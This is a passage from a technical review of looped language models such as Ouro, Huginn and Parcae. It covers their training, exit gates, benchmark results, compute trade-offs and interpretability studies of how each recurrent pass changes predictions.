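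## Ouro and looped pretraining at scale

McLeish's method adds a loop to a model that has already learned language without one. A team from ByteDance and several universities instead looped its Ouro models throughout pretraining, on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn was trained on. The models, released in October 2025, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, and both match ordinary models two to three times their size on many tests. It is unclear how much of this comes from the loop, because the comparison models learned from different data and because, in controlled experiments with equal compute, separate layers usually predict text better than repeated ones.

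### Four passes through the whole stack

Huginn repeats only its four middle layers, but Ouro repeats its entire stack, which has 24 layers in the smaller model and 48 in the larger. Four passes therefore give effective depths of 96 and 192 layers.

Training started with eight passes. The error kept spiking, so the developers switched to four after 3 trillion tokens. At that point they also created the larger model by duplicating the 24 trained layers. The data shifted over time from web pages towards mathematics and code, and the last 300 billion tokens included many questions with worked answers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes how the team then fine-tuned both models on 8.3 million examples to make "Thinking" versions, which write out a chain of thought and run the loop for every token of it.

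### An expected loss over exit passes

After each pass t, Ouro's output layer predicts the next token, and a small exit gate gives a probability λ(t) of stopping there if the loop has got that far. The probability of stopping at exactly pass t is

p(t) = λ(t) · (1 − λ(1)) · … · (1 − λ(t−1)), for t < 4

and the fourth pass takes whatever probability is left. If the gate outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the first three passes, the four stopping probabilities are 0.10, 0.27, 0.38 and 0.25. For each token, training minimises

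L = Σₜ p(t) · ℓ(t) − β · H(p)

H(p) = −Σₜ p(t) · log p(t)

Here ℓ(t) is the prediction error after pass t, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The first sum is the expected error when the stopping pass is drawn at random from p. H is the entropy of p, which is largest when all four passes are equally likely, and β sets its weight.

The entropy term prevents the gate from collapsing onto the last pass. Without it, the gate would give more weight to later passes because they usually have lower errors. Those passes would then receive more of the training signal, improve further, and gain still more weight, until the earlier passes got almost none.

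With the errors held fixed, the p that minimises L is proportional to exp(−ℓ(t)/β). The developers set β to 0.1 at first and 0.05 later. At 0.05, a pass with an error 0.05 lower gets about 2.7 times the weight, so the entropy term only softens the preference for late passes. In one four-pass model, the average weights on MMLU exam questions were 0.04%, 8.6%, 37.9% and 53.5%. Training had hardly prepared the first pass to give an answer, so a low score after one pass is poor evidence of what 24 layers could do alone.

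Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising departures from a uniform distribution over the passes. In a model with 776 million weights, the team also tried distributions that favour early exits and got higher training errors.

### Training the exit gate

In a second stage, the developers freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token, they measure how much the latest pass reduced the error and turn this into a target probability of continuing:

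I(t) = max(0, ℓ(t−1) − ℓ(t))

w(t) = σ(50 · (I(t) − 0.005))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate learns to make 1 − λ(t) match w(t). If a pass lowered the error by 0.1, the target is 0.99. If the pass did not lower the error, the target is 0.44, because I(t) cannot go below zero. Even a perfectly trained gate would therefore stop at a useless pass with a probability of only 0.56. When the model runs, a program adds up the stopping probabilities and ends the loop once their total reaches a chosen threshold.

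On MMLU, this gate reached about 66% accuracy while averaging 2.5 passes, compared with 64% for the gate from the first stage and 67% for the full four passes. A simpler rule, which exits when the state has almost stopped changing, came within one or two points of the trained gate.

Ouro's gate estimates whether the last pass helped, whereas the halting head in HRM and TRM estimates whether an answer is right. The gate's output doesn't enter the next pass, so it can't make the loop drop a bad candidate.

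### Comparisons with larger models

The table gives scores for the base models, before the "Thinking" fine-tuning. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH500 contains competition math problems. Qwen3 comes from Alibaba and Gemma 3 from Google.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 7.7 trillion | 67.4% | 71.0% | 78.9% | 82.4% |
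| Qwen3 1.7B | 36 trillion | 62.5% | 53.5% | 70.3% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 trillion | 73.2% | 71.0% | 72.9% | 59.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 58.4% | 66.3% | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 7.7 trillion | 74.6% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 76.6% | 77.7% | 83.1% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 72.1% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 83.2% |

These results are strong for the number of stored weights, but Ouro does slightly more arithmetic per token than the 4- and 8-billion-weight models it matches. Four passes through the smaller Ouro take about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 5 billion weights, and four passes through the larger one take about as much as a model with 10 billion.

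Differences in training compute don't explain the results. The smaller Ouro took about 40% as much computation to train as Qwen3 4B and over three times as much as Gemma 3 4B, by the usual estimate of six operations per token for each use of a weight. The data mix could matter more. Ouro's later training stages were rich in mathematics, code and worked solutions, and none of the comparison models was trained on the same mix.

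The MATH500 column is the least reliable. Ouro's developers scored it with their own program, and some of the other models' results look odd. For example, Gemma 3 1B got 41.0% on MATH500 but 2.1% on GSM8K, which is much easier. Scores like these probably depend partly on whether a model writes its answer in the expected format, and Ouro was trained on many question-and-answer examples.

The "Thinking" versions had more mixed results. The larger one scored 76.4% on a set of olympiad problems, just above Qwen3 8B's 75.3%, but only 50.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with Qwen3 8B's 66.7%. Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning brought no significant improvement.

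### Storing facts and using them

Ouro's developers argue that looping helps a model use what it knows but doesn't let it store more. They tested storage on small networks with 1 to 40 million weights. Each network learned invented biographies of between 20,000 and 500,000 people, seeing every biography 1,000 times. Each biography gave a name and five attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. The attributes carry about 48 bits per person. The team used each network's prediction errors to calculate how many bits it had memorised. The networks stored about 2 bits per weight whether they ran once or four times. At that rate, a million weights can hold the attributes of about 42,000 people.

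To test the use of knowledge, they trained networks on arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Each expression puts the operation before its numbers, so "+ × 5 6 7" means 5 × 6 + 7, which is 37 and leaves 14. The network has to answer without writing any steps. The table shows the best of three runs, tested on expressions as long as the longest in training.

| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
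|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run once | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Most of the gain from looping comes from ordinary depth, since 12 separate layers also did well on the shorter expressions. On expressions with 24 operations, however, three layers run four times did far better than 12 separate layers. As with Sesodia's permutation networks, the loop seems to make the solution easier to learn.

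A third task consisted of three-step questions about invented relations among 500 people, such as who is the teacher of the instructor of someone's friend. A six-layer network needed fewer training questions when it ran two or four times than when it ran once. With four passes, it also beat a network with 24 separate layers, but the developers warn that they may not have tuned the 24-layer network well enough.

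The small experiments support the claim fairly well, but the evidence from Ouro itself is weaker. Its developers compared MMLU scores after one and four passes and found the largest relative gains in subjects such as elementary mathematics (31% to 79%) and formal logic (24% to 58%), with little gain on "global facts" (36% to 39%). But high-school geography, which surely relies on stored facts, rose from 44% to 82%, while college mathematics rose only from 29% to 44%. The one-pass scores also come from a readout that had received little training.

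The developers call the use of stored facts a "search on the parametric knowledge graph", and they prove that a simplified loop can decide whether one node of a graph leads to another. As in the earlier result on graph connectivity, each pass can double the length of the paths covered, and here it also adds links stored in the weights. The method never proposes and then rejects a route, so it isn't search in the sense of comparing candidates. The proof assumes a form of attention that Ouro doesn't use, and the developers say the proof doesn't explain Ouro's scores.

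### Whether latent steps are more faithful than written ones

A model's written reasoning can be a justification for an answer it has already settled on. Ouro's developers claim that its latent steps are more faithful, meaning that they actually lead to the answer. They tested this by having models judge whether pairs of Quora questions meant the same thing. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a probe predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly, which the team took to mean that the written reasoning hardly affected it. For Ouro, a probe on the state after a given pass could not reliably predict the answer after the next pass. The second and fourth passes gave the same answer on only 361 of 1,000 pairs.

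This shows that later passes change the readout, but not that the earlier states contain reasons for the final answer. The 361 agreements are also suspiciously few. Two random guesses at a yes-or-no question would agree half the time, so the second pass gave the opposite answer more often than the same one. That could happen if one pass leaned towards "yes" and the other towards "no".

Ouro's developers define a faithful step as one that changes the answer when altered. They didn't alter any steps, and they called their test an observational proxy. Patching would be a more direct test, and Kohli and Sesodia have used it on smaller looped models. The developers also propose screening Ouro's early readouts for unsafe content because, they say, these readouts align closely with the final output. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 36% agreement they present as evidence of faithfulness.

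### What looping buys at equal cost

Whether a loop is worthwhile depends on what else the same computation could be used for. Schwethelm and colleagues, whose formula equates four passes with about 1.9 separate blocks, compared loops with extra layers. All their models had an effective depth of 20: two opening layers, two closing layers and 16 in between, which were either separate or came from a smaller block run two, four or eight times. At the best model size for each compute budget, the looped models' prediction errors, in the same units as ℓ, were higher than those of the models without loops by 0.03–0.06 with two passes, 0.05–0.08 with four and 0.09–0.12 with eight. In a run with about 20 times the largest of those budgets, the four-pass model's error was still 0.061 higher.

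If the same formula held for Ouro, the smaller model would predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 2.5 billion weights, but running it would take as much compute as running one with 5 billion. In small-scale tests, Ouro's developers also found that sharing weights between passes lowered performance. They trained looped and ordinary models of equal depth on 20 billion tokens, and the ordinary ones had higher average benchmark scores. At the largest size, the gap was 1.7 points with two passes and 2.5 with four.

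Reasoning tasks may be an exception, but the evidence conflicts. Saunshi and colleagues found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of effective depth. On simple synthetic reasoning tasks, doubling the depth by looping raised accuracy 1.19 times as much as doubling it with new layers. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on similar tasks.

*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of stored weights fixed and compared using training computation for more passes through the loop with using it for more data. With small compute budgets, the unlooped models often did better on a broad set of benchmarks. With the largest budgets, the looped models did better. A model with 370 million weights scored 20.1 with an average of six passes and 18.1 without a loop, although the unlooped model was trained on more text. The best number of passes grew with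 computation to the power 0.40, and the best number of training tokens grew with computation to the power 0.78. Ten times the computation would therefore need about 2.5 times the passes and six times the data.

The two papers are compatible. Extra layers help more than extra passes if there is memory for them, but when memory is limited, extra passes eventually help more than extra data. The gain from looping is clearer still when models have the same number of weights and the same data, with no limit on computation. A looped Parcae model with 770 million weights scored 25.1 on the same benchmarks, close to the 25.5 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion.

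While generating text, a transformer stores vectors for every earlier token, and Ouro would normally store a separate set for each pass, so looping doesn't save this kind of memory. Keeping only the last pass's set during generation cuts that memory to a quarter and barely changes Ouro's GSM8K score (78.85% instead of 78.92%).

How much sharing weights hurts a model also depends on the design. Schwethelm and colleagues tried hyperconnections, which carry several parallel copies of the running vector between passes and mix them. Adding them raised the exponent in their formula from 0.45 to 0.65, and two-pass models sometimes matched or beat ordinary ones. However, the ordinary models did not have hyperconnections and might have benefited from them too.

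### Latent reasoning against written chains

Another way to spend computation is to write a chain of thought. Earlier methods for reasoning in latent vectors matched written chains in small models but fell behind above a billion weights. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, nearly closed the gap with a model called LOTUS, built from a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. LOTUS works as follows:

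1. It places a fixed number of blank positions after the question, in blocks that correspond to the steps of a written solution.
2. It runs the whole model over these positions several times, adding the previous pass's output to the blank vectors each time.
3. It writes the answer, using the final latent vectors in place of a written chain.

Each latent position is also trained to predict one token of a correct written solution. Because the model processes all positions at once, a few passes replace a long sequence of written tokens. On GSM8K, LOTUS came within a point of the same model trained to write its reasoning, and it scored higher on average on math problems from other sources. Its reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast as the other model's when the written steps were short equations, and 6.9 times as fast when they were full sentences.

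LOTUS still depends on written reasoning because it trains its latent vectors on worked solutions. Removing either the loop or this supervision hurt the results. GSM8K problems are short, and a fixed number of blocks may not suit problems whose solutions vary greatly in length.

When Fan and colleagues decoded the latent positions, they found most of the expected steps and some valid alternatives that weren't in the training solutions. Training could produce this apparent set of candidates without any search. One part of the training scores each position separately, so a position can do well by spreading its probability over several plausible tokens. A second part, which scores the final answer, favours latent states that fit together. That selection happens during training, so it doesn't show that the trained loop compares the alternatives.

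### Why accuracy falls past the trained depth

Ouro does worse when it runs for more than four passes. The larger base model loses only about two points on MMLU by the eighth pass, but the "Thinking" version's olympiad score falls from 76.4% to 39.3%. One likely reason is that an MMLU answer takes a single prediction, while an olympiad solution takes a long chain of them, and small errors add up. Ouro's early training used eight passes, so the later training at four apparently removed its ability to run for longer. Harmful answers became rarer up to the eighth pass. The developers count this as successful extrapolation, but a model that is losing ability may also be worse at giving harmful help.

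Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, traced the decline to two kinds of failure. They trained a single transformer layer to add four-digit numbers in four passes, then ran it for longer. What happened depended on where the layer normalises its vectors, which means rescaling them to a standard size:

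- If it normalises only the input to each update, the state follows h ← h + f(N(h)). Every pass adds another update, so the state keeps growing until it leaves the range that the network can decode.
- If it normalises after the addition, the state follows h ← N(h + f(h)). The state stays bounded and settles, but often at a spurious fixed point.

Neither adding layers before and after the loop nor penalizing the difference between successive states had much effect on the drift. Varying the number of passes during training, as in Huginn's training, helped much more but didn't eliminate it.

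Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes the loop towards stable fixed points. Finding a fixed point during training would take too much computation, so the penalty applies to whatever state the loop has reached. It uses the Jacobian J, the matrix that describes how a small change in one state alters the next. Near a fixed point, whether a small disturbance eventually shrinks or grows depends on J's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the radius is 0.8, a disturbance along the corresponding direction shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten passes, and if it is 1.1, the disturbance grows 2.6-fold. Calculating the radius exactly would take far too long, so training estimates it by multiplying a random vector by J, rescaling the result and multiplying again. The penalty is the squared length of the final vector. Training also uses a random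 number of passes.

On addition, the new model stayed at 100% accuracy however long it ran. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller Ouro on 400,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over five tests.

| Version of Ouro 1.4B | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| With random passes and the penalty | 74.2% | 65.6% |

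The method more than halves the loss, but eight passes are still worse than four, even though the model was fine-tuned with up to 16. Once the loop reaches a stable fixed point, further passes leave the answer unchanged, so stability alone can't make them useful.

Prairie and colleagues worked on a related problem, in which the state explodes during training and ruins the run. They separated each pass into a linear part and the rest:

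h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e)

Here e is the encoded input, A and B are learned matrices, and R covers the attention and other nonlinear operations. If we ignore R, the state stays bounded only when A's spectral radius is below 1. Huginn's design leaves A unrestricted, and in the runs that failed, the radius had risen to 1 or more. With a radius of 1.1, 32 passes would multiply part of the state by 21. Parcae makes A diagonal and computes each diagonal entry as exp(−Δ·exp(a)), where a and the positive step size Δ are learned, so each of these entries lies between 0 and 1. This does not restrict R, but it let the models train at up to five times the highest learning rate that worked for the unrestricted design.

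Parcae also draws a separate number of passes for each text in a batch, which reduces sudden jumps in the error. Even so, its gains at test time level off near the average number of passes used in training. For a model trained with an average of m passes, the error after T passes closely follows

L(T) = L∞ + Z · exp(−z · T/m)

where L∞, Z and z are fitted constants. Since T appears only as a fraction of m, a model trained with twice as many passes needs twice as many to get the same share of its improvement. This is what one would expect if training spreads a calculation over the passes available, as it did in Sesodia's networks.

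## What each pass does in looped language models

Benchmark scores measure whether extra passes help a language model, but not what each pass changes. Olszowiec and colleagues ran eight looped models and decoded a prediction after every pass. In six of them, the most likely next token usually stayed the same after the first pass, and later passes mostly increased the model's confidence in it. Other researchers have altered the latent states of Huginn and Ouro partway through a run. They found that later passes can rebuild deleted information and continue a deduction, but found little evidence that the models compare alternative answers.

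### When the next token stops changing

The eight models belong to four families. Four of the models are versions of Ouro. Huginn and Rec-OLMo count as one family because they share a design. McLeish and colleagues made Rec-OLMo by converting OLMo 2. Parcae and LoopUS, a loop built from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, each form their own family. Ouro and LoopUS are carry loops, and the rest are re-read loops.

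For each token, Olszowiec and colleagues identified the first pass after which the model's top choice no longer changes. If the top choices after four passes are "ten", "two", "ten" and "ten", the token counts as settled at the third pass. The table gives results for the models' written solutions to competition problems from the MATH data set.

| Model | Passes run | Layers before the first readout | Tokens settled at the first pass | Pass by which 90% had settled |
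|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 24 | 82% | 3 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 6 | 24 | 83% | 2 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 48 | 89% | 2 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 6 | 48 | 90% | 2 |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8 | 24 | 90% | 2 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 14 | 88% | 2 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 28 | 34% | 2 |
| Huginn | 16 | 8 | 42% | 8 |

On average across four kinds of prompt, the first six models settled 76–89% of their answer tokens at the first pass. LoopUS settled only 33% at the first pass but 96% by the second. Huginn also started at 33% and took 8 to 11 passes to reach 90%.

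The amount of computation in a pass varies widely between models. The larger Ouro has used 48 layers by its first readout, while Huginn has used eight and reaches 36 to 48 only by its eighth to eleventh pass. Much of the contrast between Huginn and Ouro may therefore come from depth alone. But depth can't explain all the differences between models, since Rec-OLMo has settled most tokens after 14 layers and LoopUS has settled few after 28.

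The loop keeps changing the probabilities after a token settles. In the six early-settling models, 73–88% of the total change in the output distribution came after the top choice was final, and the gap between the two leading tokens kept growing. This is refinement in a weak sense, because the later passes make the prediction more confident without changing the top choice. Ouro's exit gate did not signal a stop until three to four passes after the token had settled.

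Later passes can also gather information. When prompts stated the answer to a question before asking it, the last layer of Ouro 1.4B's block initially gave the answer about an eighth of the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. By the last pass, the answer got twice the even share. Huginn reached a similar level more gradually, whereas Parcae and Rec-OLMo stayed near the even share and LoopUS's attention to the answer fell almost to zero.

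How early a model chooses each token is a poor measure of reasoning that extends over many tokens. Most words in a written solution are easy to predict from the words before them, and here the model had already written those earlier words using all its passes. Olszowiec and colleagues did not test what happens when a model writes its whole answer with fewer passes. Even if 89% of tokens settle immediately, 110 tokens in a 1,000-token solution still change later, and one of them could be the digit that decides the answer. If the changes were independent, about 90% of 20-token sentences would contain at least one.

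### Which pass predicts best

Olszowiec and colleagues measured how accurately each model predicted the next token within the prompt, where the correct token is known. The base versions of Ouro, which were trained with four passes, did best at the third or fourth. By the sixth, the smaller one's accuracy had dropped from 60.5% to 58.0%. Huginn improved from 45.4% to 62.0%, with nearly all of the gain by the tenth pass, and then stayed level. Parcae and Rec-OLMo gained two to four percentage points in the first few passes. LoopUS rose from 24.0% to 42.1% at its second pass and hardly changed after that.

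The "Thinking" versions of Ouro predicted the text of most prompts best at the first or second pass. In the smaller version, later passes corrected the predictions for 7.0% of tokens and spoiled them for 9.1%. Fine-tuning on worked answers probably does little to preserve a model's ability to predict the text of questions. Since that is a different skill from solving them, these results don't establish that the models overthink.

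For 3–11% of prompt tokens, an earlier pass predicted the right token but the last pass did not. A majority vote over the passes did not beat the best single pass in any model, though. If the passes were separate guesses with different errors, a vote should have helped at least sometimes.

### Extending the loop's last correction

Stronger evidence that the later passes help with solving comes from a method called LoopCD. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, compare the scores that a model gives each token after the first and last passes, then push the final scores further in the direction they have moved:

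z′ = z(R) + ω · (z(R) − z(1))

Here z(1) and z(R) are the scores after the first and last passes, and ω sets how much of the change between them is added to the final score. Suppose token A scores 5.0 after both passes, while token B rises from 3.0 to 4.8. Ordinary decoding picks A. With ω at 0.5, B's score becomes 4.8 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5.7 and A's stays at 5.0, so the model picks B.

An adaptive version that pushes harder when the two leading tokens are close raised the larger Ouro Thinking model's score on the 2024 AIME from 61.9% to 73.3% without retraining. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four problems. On a larger set of olympiad problems, the score rose from 64.1% to 67.3%. Average gains on multiple-choice tests ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 points across the models.

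LoopCD works mainly by changing close decisions. Liu and colleagues sorted multiple-choice science questions by the gap between a model's two leading options. LoopCD added 6.4 to 13.3 points in four models on the fifth of questions with the smallest gaps, but at most 0.4 points on the fifth with the largest.

These results also make the prompt-text scores of the Thinking models look less worrying. If the first pass gave better predictions of what to write, pushing the predictions further away from it should have made the answers worse. Instead, the loop seems to move in a useful direction and stop too soon, which fits refinement. With LoopCD, models that ran half their usual passes matched or beat their normal full-depth averages on multiple-choice tests, so a straight-line extrapolation can replace the second half of the loop. That would be surprising if the second half were rejecting candidates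 and trying new ones, but this comparison is not demanding, since halving the passes without LoopCD lowered scores by at most 1.3 points.

LoopCD might also help a model that searches, because pushing the output away from a rejected first answer would strengthen the rejection. In either case, the decoding program compares the passes outside the network.

### Whether harder problems take more passes

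If the loop adapted its computation to the problem, its predictions and states should keep changing for longer on harder problems. Olszowiec and colleagues compared the five difficulty levels in MATH and found almost no difference. The average number of times the top choice changed per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels. The share of tokens whose states settled, meaning that the last steps were less than a quarter as large as the first, varied by less than three percentage points. The one exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where the top choice changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

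Wang and Reid (2026) got a different impression from single prompts in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Their method estimates how a small change in one layer's state would affect a later state, averages this over many texts, and uses the result to read words from the middle of the network. When they asked the larger Ouro to complete a sentence about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was the top readout at the end of the first pass. For a sentence about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, only words such as "footwear" were readable in the first pass, and "Italy" appeared in the second. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable from the second pass, but the full answer settled only in the fourth.

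A handful of prompts can't establish a general rule, but the two findings are compatible. Wang and Reid tracked only the token that depended on the deduction, while the MATH figures average over every word of a solution. A harder problem may lead a model to write a longer solution without making the typical word harder to choose. The arithmetic exception fits this explanation, because a short sum has fewer easy words to dilute the average.

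### A repeating cycle of layers

Blayney and colleagues found cycles in which each layer settles at its own fixed point. For example, if the first layer of a two-layer block halves the state and the second adds 3, a state that enters at 6 drops to 3 and returns to 6 on every pass. To find such cycles in real models, they measured how far each layer's state was from its value at the 128th pass. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model approached a cycle quickly, while Ouro 1.4B kept drifting.

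The drift in Ouro agrees with measurements by Olszowiec and colleagues, who found that only 10–19% of token states settled in Ouro 1.4B. In the larger Ouro, which Blayney's main tests did not include, 93–96% settled within six passes. The evidence on Huginn is less consistent. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* placed it among the models that do not settle, whereas Blayney and colleagues found orbits and steady drifts only rarely.

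Supplying the input at every pass seems to be an important cause of these cycles. When Blayney and colleagues tested untrained networks, most designs settled if they received the input at every pass, and none settled properly without it. Ouro's vector normalisation kept the state unstable even when the researchers supplied the input at every pass.

They also examined what the layers do within each pass. Ordinary transformers tend to go through stages, first mixing information between tokens, then building a representation of the content, and finally sharpening the prediction of the next token. Most of the looped models repeat such stages in every pass:

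- Ouro's attention follows a pattern much like that of an ordinary Llama model, from start to finish, in each pass.
- The converted models keep the stages of the models they came from, with the loop repeating the middle ones.
- Parcae resembles a version of itself that the researchers trained with a single pass.
- Huginn repeats its own pattern, which doesn't match any ordinary model they examined.

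Ouro has no separate closing layers, so each pass ends with a state that is close to a prediction. The early layers of the next pass turn that state back into a less word-like form. When Ouro runs well beyond four passes, its stages drift from the pattern they followed in training, which may help explain why its accuracy falls.

Once a model reaches its cycle, further passes repeat the same computation on the same states, so any search must already have finished. Earlier passes could still do almost anything. Blayney and colleagues found that the accuracy of a probe reading answers from Huginn's states rose for about ten passes, and Huginn's predictions settled over roughly the same period.

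Pappone and colleagues suggest more broadly, based on their small model with three loops, that loops make small adjustments and the moves between blocks make larger ones. They divided the jump from one loop to the next by the average step inside the first loop, and the ratio was well above 1. However, steps inside a loop shrink as it runs, so running the loop for longer is enough to lower the average and raise the ratio. They also describe successive steps as increasingly orthogonal, but the cosine between them settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, an angle of 50 to 60 degrees, so the steps still point broadly the same way.

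### Recovering from noise and edits

Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the state at the start of the loop and compared the models' answers with those from undisturbed runs. Ouro's answers survived noise as large as the state. With noise four times as large, every carry loop produced broken text or fluent text unrelated to the prompt. The re-read loops still produced answers of their usual quality with noise 50 times as large as the state.

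The difference comes from where each model keeps the prompt. A carry loop holds it only in the state, so heavy noise in the starting state destroys it, while a re-read loop receives an intact copy at every pass. In the toy rule h/2 + x from the first section, a disturbance of 50 halves at each pass and falls below 0.001 after 16 passes. Neither the number of passes nor smoothing the state explains the robustness, since LoopUS runs for up to 20 passes and has a smoothing gate but was as fragile as Ouro.

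The noise test is therefore better evidence about how the models store the prompt than about whether they can correct reasoning errors. The recovery was also incomplete. The models always wrote their top choice of word, so identical final states would have produced identical text. With the strongest noise, the similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed answers was only 0.39 to 0.77, where 1 means identical, so the starting state must still have changed some word choices.

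Wang and Reid tested how much Huginn depends on being given the prompt again at each pass. Partway through a 16-pass run, they changed one word of the prompt but left the latent state alone. In all 30 tests, Huginn's final output matched the new prompt, even when the change came at the 12th pass. Huginn therefore recomputes its answer from the input rather than keeping a finished result in memory. This makes a long search unlikely on such short prompts, because the latent state would have to store which candidates had failed. Huginn might use its state differently on harder problems.

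Ouro can't read the prompt again, but it can undo smaller edits to its state. Wang and Reid swapped one intermediate concept for another in the larger Ouro's state, such as one country for another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. When they held the new concept in place through the second, third and fourth passes, the answer changed in 38% of trials. When they edited only the second pass, it changed in 21%. When that single edit failed, the new answer rose to a typical rank of 7 after the second pass and then fell to 44, while the original answer returned to first place.

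They also deleted the single direction that represented the concept. Deleting it in the second pass alone never changed a correct answer, but deleting ten directions there left only six of 42 answers correct. So the later passes can rebuild a small part of the state from what remains, which is another reason not to conclude much from the single-direction deletions in HRM.

### One block, different operations

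The number of steps Sesodia's networks completed per pass depended on how many passes they had. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked what determines which operation a block with fixed weights performs next. They trained small looped networks to take eight steps along the links of a graph and decoded the position after each pass. Within one network, some walks advanced about one node per pass and others about two. Once the network reached the answer, it stayed there.

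The researchers then froze a network and inserted a small linear layer J just before one extra pass:

h(t+1) = f(J(h(t)))

J changes each position's vector separately, so it can't look up a link in the graph, and the frozen block f still has to do that. With one version of J, the block advanced one node past its answer in 99.6% of cases, and with another it advanced two nodes in 98.2%. The same weights can therefore perform different operations, depending on the state that enters them.

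Much of the switching happens through attention. An attention head assigns a weight to each position, then combines the contents of those positions using the weights. Wu and colleagues copied only the attention weights from the two-node runs into the one-node runs, which kept their own contents. This raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. They found a similar effect in a lightly fine-tuned Ouro model that had to track who was holding a letter after eight exchanges. The model solved none of 256 problems without a trained linear layer and 251 with one. Copying just the attention weights of 16 heads from the runs with the layer into the runs without it solved 248.

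This could be compatible with another result from Olszowiec and colleagues, who found that attention heads keep their roles from pass to pass. They described each head by averages, such as how far back it attends and how widely it spreads its attention. A head that always retrieves the next link could keep the same averages while retrieving a different link on each pass.

Shared weights don't prevent search, because a block that can switch operations could in principle propose an answer in one pass and check it in the next. But the operations Wu and colleagues found were all moves along a single path, and they became unreliable when repeated. Accuracy fell to 56.3% after three extra one-node moves in a row.

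### Looking for intermediate results

If a loop replaces a written chain of thought, its intermediate results should appear before its answer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested this on Huginn with arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the model had to answer 7 without writing down the 6. Huginn solved only 19% of the full set. The test tracked how highly the readouts ranked each digit over 16 passes, using 67 problems that Huginn solved and in which the intermediate result and the answer were both single digits.

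The intermediate digit and the answer both rose quickly in the first few passes, with the answer generally ahead, although the researchers had expected the intermediate digit to rise first. In most examples the two swapped places at around the sixth pass. This could mean that Huginn revises its answer using the intermediate result, but the researchers did not test this. Their readouts also depended heavily on the decoding method. After the last layer of the block, decoding the state directly gave irrelevant words such as "friendships", while decoding it through Huginn's closing layers gave plausible digits. After the first layer, the pattern was reversed.

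This negative result is weak because the problems were easy enough that Huginn may have memorized some answers, and because the network could represent a 6 in a form that neither decoder detects. The "Italy" readout in Ouro shows that an intermediate concept can appear in a looped language model before the answer that depends on it. Even so, Huginn's score on GSM8K without written steps rises only from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, which suggests that it doesn't do much multi-step mathematics inside the loop.

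### Answers that appear and disappear

One of Wang and Reid's examples looks more like search. They asked Ouro which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, and it correctly answered the Italian lira. In the network's internal states, the wrong answer "euro" was most prominent in the second pass and then faded, while "Italy" grew stronger with every pass. Wang and Reid call "euro" a rejected alternative, but they did not check whether it faded because it failed some test, such as having the wrong date. Growing evidence for Italy may simply have outweighed the association between "currency" and "2002". Huginn got the question wrong, and "Italy" barely appeared in its states.

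Huginn often changes its answer, but many of the changes are not corrections. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) tracked its choices on 128 four-option exam questions from MMLU. Between the fourth pass and the 32nd, Huginn corrected 24 wrong answers, changed seven right answers to wrong ones, and switched from one wrong answer to another on 30 questions. So 44% of the switches away from a wrong answer ended at the right one, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the other three options at random. On 128 science questions, the share was 31%, but Huginn's final accuracy was only 21%, slightly below chance, so those switches are weak evidence of how it reasons.

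Luo and Yu also tested whether later passes tend to move the model away from its current answer. They took the changes in the four options' scores between an intermediate pass and the last, and shuffled them among the options in every possible way. On the MMLU questions, Huginn kept its intermediate answer in 78.1% of cases, compared with 82.3% under the shuffled changes. They found no clear difference in Ouro. A gap like Huginn's would appear if the model tested and rejected its answers. It would also appear if the model's early top-scoring answers led partly by chance, because more computation would tend to shrink that part of the lead.

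## GPT-6 Astra and hidden reasoning

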